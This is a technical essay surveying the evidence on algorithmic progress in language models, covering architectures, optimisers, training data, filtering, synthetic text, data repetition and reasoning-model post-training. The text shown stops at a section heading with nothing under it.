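A better recurrent network can compete with a transformer. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters to compare ordinary transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can train in parallel. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The 352-fold gain from an old LSTM to a transformer therefore doesn't measure the value of attention itself, because a network without attention can match the transformer, at least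 in loss.

The study also has no experiments on training data and does not cover post-training. One online critic counts more than 40 innovations in the field and lists methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the researchers did not test. These include routing among hundreds of small experts, compressing attention's memory, predicting several tokens at once and the Muon optimiser. The researchers answer that their account stops in 2023. That is fair, but it makes the 88% figure weak evidence about the models of the past three years.

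*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts the combined gain from improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at perhaps tenfold. This is a rough guess, as the essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models.

### Which improvements need scale

Sanderson and colleagues had already proposed sorting advances by whether they need a lot of compute. A compute-dependent advance brings little benefit, or does harm, at low compute but helps greatly at high compute. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at both. From published results, they estimated gains for three advances they classed as compute-dependent: 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the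 earlier ones. They estimated gains of about 1.7 each for two compute-independent advances, rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

They then tested several of these methods on small GPT-2-style models, training each for 50,000 steps:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
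| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model and had nearly no effect on the larger one, as the researchers had predicted. But neither showed a benefit, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they would help at larger scale. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model doubled in size, so that label doesn't fit them well.

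At least one entry is also doubtful. The larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1. The results support the idea that some methods need scale, but two model sizes are too few to show which methods do.

### Mixture-of-experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts, which lets it store more without doing more arithmetic per token.

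Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models to find how much compute mixture-of-experts architectures save (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025). The saving grew with the training budget and as the fraction of active experts fell. For a model with about 3% of its experts active, they predicted a more than sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP.

One experiment compared a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion, but only 0.85 billion were active for each token. Its training therefore took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one seventh of the dense model's 3.7 × 10²², and it still reached a slightly lower loss.

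*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits mixture-of-experts with only a twofold gain, which it treats as constant. That figure comes from published comparisons, many of them older. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that the benefit of routing diminished as models grew in one 2022 study and dropped sharply beyond 256 experts in another. Newer designs use many small experts and often add a few shared ones that process every token, which may explain why they do better.

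Forethought argues that mixture-of-experts is a scale-dependent improvement, and cites another estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 3,360-fold total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But much of this gain came from designs that appeared after 2023, so it doesn't belong in an account of progress up to that year.

Part of Ant Group's gain could also be attributed to scale, because the efficient model had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it was compared with. The efficient model has to keep all of its parameters in memory, even though it uses only 5% of them for each token.

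### Cheaper attention

As a transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and uses them to compute later ones. Standard attention has many "heads" that run in parallel, each with its own keys and values, and the store becomes very large in long texts. To shrink it, all heads share one set of keys and values in multi-query attention, and each group of heads shares a set in grouped-query attention. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores a compressed version of the keys and values.

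The main benefit of multi-query attention comes when people use the model. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the original translation experiments, it cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training took about as long as before. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 1, the same as for a method with no benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits this family of methods with making long inputs practical, but its author found no good way to quantify that.

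FlashAttention is another case in which training time doesn't depend only on FLOP. It reorders the attention calculation to move less data in and out of the chip's slower memory. In the 110-million-parameter model of Sanderson and colleagues, it cut training from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the FLOP.

Design choices that make attention more efficient can hurt performance on long inputs, especially in combination. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data, varying only small design choices found in well-known open models. On tests with inputs of 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst combination scored 47% lower than the best. Sliding-window attention, in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens, lowered scores by about one point on its own but by nine on average when the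 model also used grouped-query attention.

Scores on ordinary short tests explained only 17% of the variation in the long-input results. A laboratory that picked its architecture by loss or by short benchmarks could easily choose one that performs poorly on long documents.

### The Muon optimiser

At each step of training, the computer calculates a gradient, which tells it how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW, long the standard optimiser, uses recent gradients to set the size of the step separately for every parameter. Muon instead treats the parameters of a layer as one matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as

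M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives the strength of the update in each. A few strong directions can dominate the update. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so every direction gets equal strength and the layer also learns from the weaker ones.

According to early reports, Muon needed half as much compute as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the speedup of the best new optimisers fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times in models below a billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The gain seemed likely to vanish at larger scales.

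Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offer a different explanation. Muon kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the learning rate and related settings correctly for each model size, but the gain quickly disappeared when the adjustment was wrong. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also finds a steady gain, of 1.55, with almost the same scaling exponent for both optimisers.

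Muon's gain is therefore probably real, modest and roughly constant when researchers tune both optimisers well. These comparisons are delicate because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated compute, so slightly worse settings for one optimiser can hide the gain or produce a false one.

Muon also works better than AdamW with the very large batches that developers use to spread big training runs over more chips. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that several leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon.

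An optimiser that reaches a lower loss on the same number of tokens isn't necessarily better, however. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that AdamW did better than Muon on small language models when compared by training time, because Muon's extra calculations took more than half of its training time. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

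### Differences that small experiments miss

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether such experiments are large enough by training 64 models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of high-quality text. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000.

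One of the designs adds "Canon layers", which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it and add less than 0.2% to a transformer's parameters. In the smaller academic experiments, their benefit was generally less than the random variation between runs. In the larger ones, transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. The layers raised MMLU scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points. At 8 billion parameters, a model with them needed about 28% fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of a model without them, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4.

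The larger experiments used both more tokens and better text than the earlier ones, and Allen-Zhu can't say which made the difference visible. The results also don't show that the benefit of Canon layers depends on scale. In the runs on one trillion tokens, the saving was 25% at 1.3 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion and 28% at 8 billion, with no clear trend. The earlier experiments may have been too noisy to detect a benefit that was already there. It had already appeared on artificial tasks in models with under 100 million parameters, at less than a hundredth of the cost per run.

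Tuning can matter as much as architecture. Allen-Zhu's plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than NVIDIA's on an average of ten tests, with the same data and budget. Adding Canon layers, an architectural change, raised a similar average of 13 tests by only 0.8 points.

Most of the 64 models were linear models, which keep a fixed-size memory, as an LSTM does, but can train in parallel. Without Canon layers, the more complex Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size. When both had Canon layers, their average scores were within 0.3 points of each other. Much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage had apparently come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which the far simpler Canon layers can also do.

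On standard benchmarks, these linear models matched or beat transformers. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, compared with 68% for the best linear model of that size. The linear models' memory could easily hold five names and years, but they had not learned to keep ordinary facts that they might need later. A transformer can go back and look them up in the text.

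## What training data contributes

In most of the experiments so far, researchers kept the training text the same and changed the network or the way they trained it. To measure what data contributes, they change only the text. Since losses are comparable only on the same text, most studies compare benchmark scores, or loss on one separate collection of text.

### Turning web pages into training text

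Most public datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained more than 70 models of 1.7 billion parameters to test the steps that turn it into training text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a competition for the same purpose. All entrants get the same pool of raw text, up to 240 trillion tokens in total, and the same training program, and they compete only on the dataset. The main score, Core, is an average over 22 tests on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result. Models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 29 billion tokens, gave these results:

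| Step | Core score without it | Core score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the original pages, instead of using Common Crawl's own text files | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Filtering with a classifier | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Adding Wikipedia, books, papers and code to C4, an older web dataset | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Adding the same sources to DCLM-Baseline, the project's best web dataset | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The rows have different starting points, so their gains don't add up to a total.

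Extraction strips menus, advertising and program code from web pages. Common Crawl's ready-made text files keep too much of this clutter. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three extraction programs on the same pages and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived filtering in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. Combining the versions gave up to 71% more tokens with about the same Core score. The choice of program mattered much more for tables. When 7-billion-parameter models got a fifth of their training text from pages with tables, their scores on questions about tables ranged from 1.6% to 11.9%, and the lowest score came from a program that generally deletes tables. *Dripper* (2025) reports that in a controlled run on 63 billion tokens, extraction with a small language model led to better test results than extraction with one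 of the standard programs.

Deduplication removes copies of the same text, but Penedo and colleagues found that removing more duplicates did not produce better models. They first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, working backwards from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them did little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine tenths they removed. The pages they kept had no copy in any later snapshot, and many were advertisements or lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

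Mixing other sources, such as Wikipedia and books, into the web text helped the weaker web datasets and harmed the best one, though these differences are less certain than the others in the table. When Li, Gardner and colleagues repeated runs of this size three times, a later version of the Core score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points. The Core tests also favour general language understanding. The DataComp-LM project still added code and mathematics datasets for its largest model.

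### Choosing text with a classifier

A quality classifier is a small program that scores every document by how much it resembles a set of good examples. Developers then keep only the documents with the highest scores. The choice of examples greatly affects how well the trained model performs. In the DataComp-LM experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues reached a Core score of 41.0 when the examples were answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The score was 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, lower than the 36.9 reached with a web dataset made without a quality classifier.

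Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 cut their dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. With the same amount of training, using the filtered data raised a model's MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also made the model generally worse at predicting forum posts and ordinary web text.

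The compute that a filter saves is harder to measure. The DataComp-LM project's final model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio, so it used more compute than it needed to reach its score and is a poor baseline.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate, from more than 500 models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP. Its researchers selected documents that resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks. Training on this text took 4.7 times less compute to reach a given benchmark score than training on lightly cleaned web text. It took 1.8 or 2.5 times less than training on text chosen by the DataComp-LM classifier, depending on the pool of documents. Dividing 4.7 by these two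 figures suggests that the DataComp-LM classifier alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 in one pool and 1.9 in the other.

Classifiers don't work quite as their designers intended. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that stricter filtering raised test scores but often made models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The reason lies in what a classifier computes. An ideal one gives document x the score

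s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding x in the good collection and in the web at large. A document therefore scores highly if it is much more typical of the good collection than of the web. The filter mainly removes text that looks like ordinary web clutter, and what remains need not resemble the good collection as a whole.

Filtering also matters less as compute grows. In the experiments with benchmark-matched text, keeping the top 3% of documents worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether enough compute makes filters useless. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models on each for as many passes as helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered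 versions than on the unfiltered text. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually overtook all the others. Given enough training, these larger models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order.

They estimate that an entire 240-trillion-token crawl would become better training data than a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they cite for the largest pretraining runs. They extrapolated the estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering therefore saves compute for now, but its gain shrinks with scale, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows.

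### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers can also have a language model write training text, either by rephrasing existing pages, for instance as questions and answers, or by writing new documents in the style of a textbook. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speedup, and textbook-style text alone was notably worse than web text. Because the web text was unfiltered and rephrasing cleans up bad pages, a filter might have produced part of the same gain.

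The advantage of rewritten text looks smaller when it is compared with well-filtered web text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on half synthetic and half original text. The baseline, trained on the filtered web dataset DataComp-LM, averaged 13.8 across 12 tests. Rewriting pages as tutorials, lists of questions, tables or mathematics problems raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and mathematics problems raised it most. Most earlier rephrasing methods, such as imitating the style of Wikipedia, did worse than the baseline. The 12 tests include mathematics problems and questions about tables, so the best formats may have done well partly because they resemble the tests.

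Synthetic text doesn't seem to help mainly by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with 1 billion parameters produced slightly better training text than one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). But a weak generator isn't always enough. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters produced no useful rephrasings when the aim was to teach another model the contents of a small set of articles.

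The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text, which can be trivial or very large. By the usual approximations, a 1-billion-parameter generator uses about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP to produce a token, and training a 70-billion-parameter model on that token takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about 200 times as much. But if a 27-billion-parameter model generates text for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, generating the text takes 7.5 times as much compute as training on it.

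Distillation raises the same accounting problem. A "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", often from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the actual next token alone. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early Google language model, for 3% of the compute. This is a gain of about 33-fold if only the student's compute is counted, but the student and teacher together took 103% of BERT's compute.

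Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that if the teacher already exists or will train many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining is better. When a laboratory distils a small model from a large one, some of the small model's apparent efficiency comes from the large model's training.

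### Millidge's claim that progress is mostly data

Millidge argued in August 2025 that data had been a large part of so-called algorithmic progress for about three years. Apart from training on tasks that a program can grade, which the next section covers, he could name few new methods with a large effect. He also noted that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenues of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI laboratories. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. This spending shows that laboratories believe better data is valuable, but it doesn't measure what they get for the money.

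Data can look better than it is when developers choose it to suit the tests, as Millidge partly concedes. By "high quality" he means text that fits the tasks people want models to do, and he compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam. He suspects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody measures that.

Models trained on text that resembled ten standard benchmarks ranked first on those ten but third on 39 others, where they scored 44.2 points against 46.3 for models trained on text selected by the DataComp-LM filter. Models trained on text matched to the 39 benchmarks instead still did at least as well on the original ten as the DataComp-LM models. Matching data to a few tests therefore partly trades one ability for another, but matching it to a wide range of tests can improve general ability. A later section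 covers how this distorts comparisons between models.

The estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is based on loss, whereas Millidge is referring to test scores. As with the educational web pages, a dataset can raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Data could therefore explain most of the progress on tests but little of the 22,000-fold gain. Epoch AI finds the argument for data plausible, but notes that some estimates still show very fast progress after attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

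Millidge suggested settling the question by training an old and a new model recipe on old and new data, with the same compute. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 Patel and Han published a small version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include each year's architecture, optimiser and training settings. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

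They combined recipes with datasets and trained the models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens, and they tuned the learning rate for the different recipes. All models used the same tokeniser and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The yardstick was OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the compute-equivalent gains were:

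| Source of improvement | Gain per year | Gain from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both, measured together | 1.57× | about 15× |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.87× | about 44× |

Compounding 1.57 over six years gives the joint gain of 15. This is only a third of the product of the separate gains and only slightly more than the gain from data alone, so the two improvements must overlap a good deal, and the credit due to each depends on which comes first. If a developer switches to the new data first, the gain is 12, and the new recipe then adds only another factor of 1.25. If the new recipe comes first, the gain is 3.7, and the data then adds a factor of about 4.1. Measured logarithmically, data accounts for more than half of the progress in both cases, with 92% in the first and 52% in the second.

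Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. This result is compatible with a large overlap between the gains. If scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and recipes and datasets improved in equal steps every year, a grid with separate gains of 12 and 3.7 and a joint gain of 15 would still be 97% additive. This is because the overlap is largest when the newest recipes are used with the newest datasets, and most of the 49 combinations include an older recipe or dataset. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise.

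The experiment's main limitation is its small scale, as its largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than the largest current ones. The evidence on filtering suggests the data gain would shrink in larger models, and Patel and Han themselves expect that it might. The gain from model recipes could well grow, since some architectural improvements only help at scale. For these reasons, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably overstates data's lead over model recipes in frontier models.

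The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that added medical papers, legal opinions and computer code to web text, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with the tests' easy questions in everyday English. The ranking might have been different on tests of coding or law. The experiment also leaves out synthetic text and new sources such as work by paid experts, which may have become the most valuable kinds of data. Most of the datasets it covers are selections from the same Common Crawl, which limits how much developers can improve them.

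### How much text is left, and what repeating it is worth

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), cited by Mohri and colleagues, estimated that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work's forecast that training datasets would match the whole stock of public human-written text as early as 2026. Filtering makes the usable stock much smaller. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion.

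The simplest answer is to train on the same text several times. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla formula to repeated text and found that the benefit diminishes after about four passes. Their formula implied that further passes would never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty:

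L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes, so UR is the total number of training tokens, D. With a single pass, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with each further pass and is greater for large models and small datasets. Beyond a certain number of passes, extra compute helps more when used to train a larger model than to repeat the data again.

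*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated and unique text from high-quality sources, keeping those sources' share of the training data the same. Training twice on half as much Wikipedia text raised the loss only modestly, but heavier repetition raised it substantially. The effect varied greatly by subject.

The value of repeated text also depends on the training settings. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero at each step, makes memorisation harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Baron and colleagues found that the best amount of weight decay grows about 1.6 times when the number of passes doubles, and about 1.3 times when the model's size doubles. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called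 ensembling. Adding models to an ensemble usually reduces overfitting, whereas enlarging a single model makes it worse.

On a dataset of 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. When text is scarce, a better method can therefore reach losses that more compute alone cannot. Compute-equivalent gain, the usual measure of improvement, has no finite value at a loss of 3.20 because no amount of compute would bring the earlier recipe down that far.

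Nobody has shown this at a realistic size. The datasets in these experiments had at most 400 million unique tokens, as did those in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which also recommends strong weight decay. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, 2026) extrapolate to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, and arrive at an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. This parameter estimate is little more than a guess, because 5 trillion tokens is 12,500 times more than the largest dataset they trained on. The ensemble would also be extremely expensive to run.

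Synthetic text may extend the supply of training data further than repetition does. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that generates training text from a limited set of real documents. It estimates that this was worth 5.2 times as many unique tokens as repeating the documents. Some theorists warn of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and get worse with each generation. Kang and colleagues found no sign of this with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the predicted patterns. They tested only one generation. The advantage of adding textbook-style text also seemed to shrink as models grew.

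## What training after pretraining and longer reasoning contribute

Most of the evidence so far concerns pretraining. Since late 2024, however, laboratories have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first. Developers make these models by further training a pretrained model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

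### Learning from checked answers

This further training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the score of each attempt instead of copying examples. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical procedure:

1. The model gets 48 mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000 and writes 16 solutions to each. It picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ. Each can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of final solution.
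2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's own reward. The difference is the solution's advantage.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those of solutions with a negative advantage less probable.
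5. The updated model gets new problems.

In symbols, the advantage of solution i is

Âᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)

and many recipes also divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL of this kind therefore works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and so it depends on pretraining.

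Models also learn slowly from RL for the compute it uses. Pretraining provides a correct next token at every position, whereas in RL a solution thousands of tokens long is only marked right or wrong as a whole. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips to generate solutions and only 16 to update the model.

### More computation for one answer

A model that reasons for 30 times as many tokens uses at least 30 times as much compute on its answer. It can use the extra tokens to break a problem into steps, check its work or try another approach.

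Another way to spend more is to sample many answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1% and N = 100, this comes to 63%. The extra attempts help only if a program or person can pick out the right answer.

Longer reasoning tends to bring logarithmic returns, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of points to the score. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. Such a chart can't show how clever the reasoning is because, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, brute-force sampling from ordinary models produces curves of much the same shape.

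### A new method that opened new ways to scale

The first reasoning models needed little extra training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they started from. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. This little extra compute can't explain the jump in ability, so a change of method must have started it.

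The method then let developers scale two more things, RL compute and compute per answer. RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI showed Grok 4 using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Gains from this later growth are partly due to scale, although compute per answer is not part of training compute.

### How large the first gain was

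In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from o1's reasoning method. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the training compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model from which o1 was probably made.

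The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across that test and two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Results were similar for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training.

Epoch AI described this as an improvement as big as the one from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the transformer's gain depends heavily on scale, and the estimates given earlier measure loss, not benchmark scores.

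Epoch acknowledges other weaknesses in the estimate. Few models had usable data, and the pairings of old and new models were guesses. Later GPT models also had better pretraining methods, which makes the fitted curve too steep and may make the gain from reasoning look too small. The calculation also ignores the extra compute used to generate longer answers, which biases the estimate in the other direction. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

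Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch examined, but it raised scores by more than five points on most of the others. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Epoch suspects that reasoning helps most on tasks whose answers a program can check, since developers can train models directly on such tasks.

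Broader trends fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on a combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, though it began some months before o1's release. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

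### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, but did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to how little compute it took to scale up post-training. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so they could triple post-training while adding little to the total. In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve similar overall performance on a model that cost $20 million to pretrain, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.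 The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because RL needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks take time to collect. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic. Josh You of Epoch, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

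A smaller model with less training compute can therefore beat a larger one if its post-training is better, so neither parameter count nor total training compute reliably ranks models whose post-training differs. But the comparison doesn't show that compute had become less important. Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, and OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may also have learned from text that a larger model wrote, in which case the figures omit some of the compute used to produce it. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4.5's extra pretraining was wasted, as the next section discusses.

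### Better training or longer answers?

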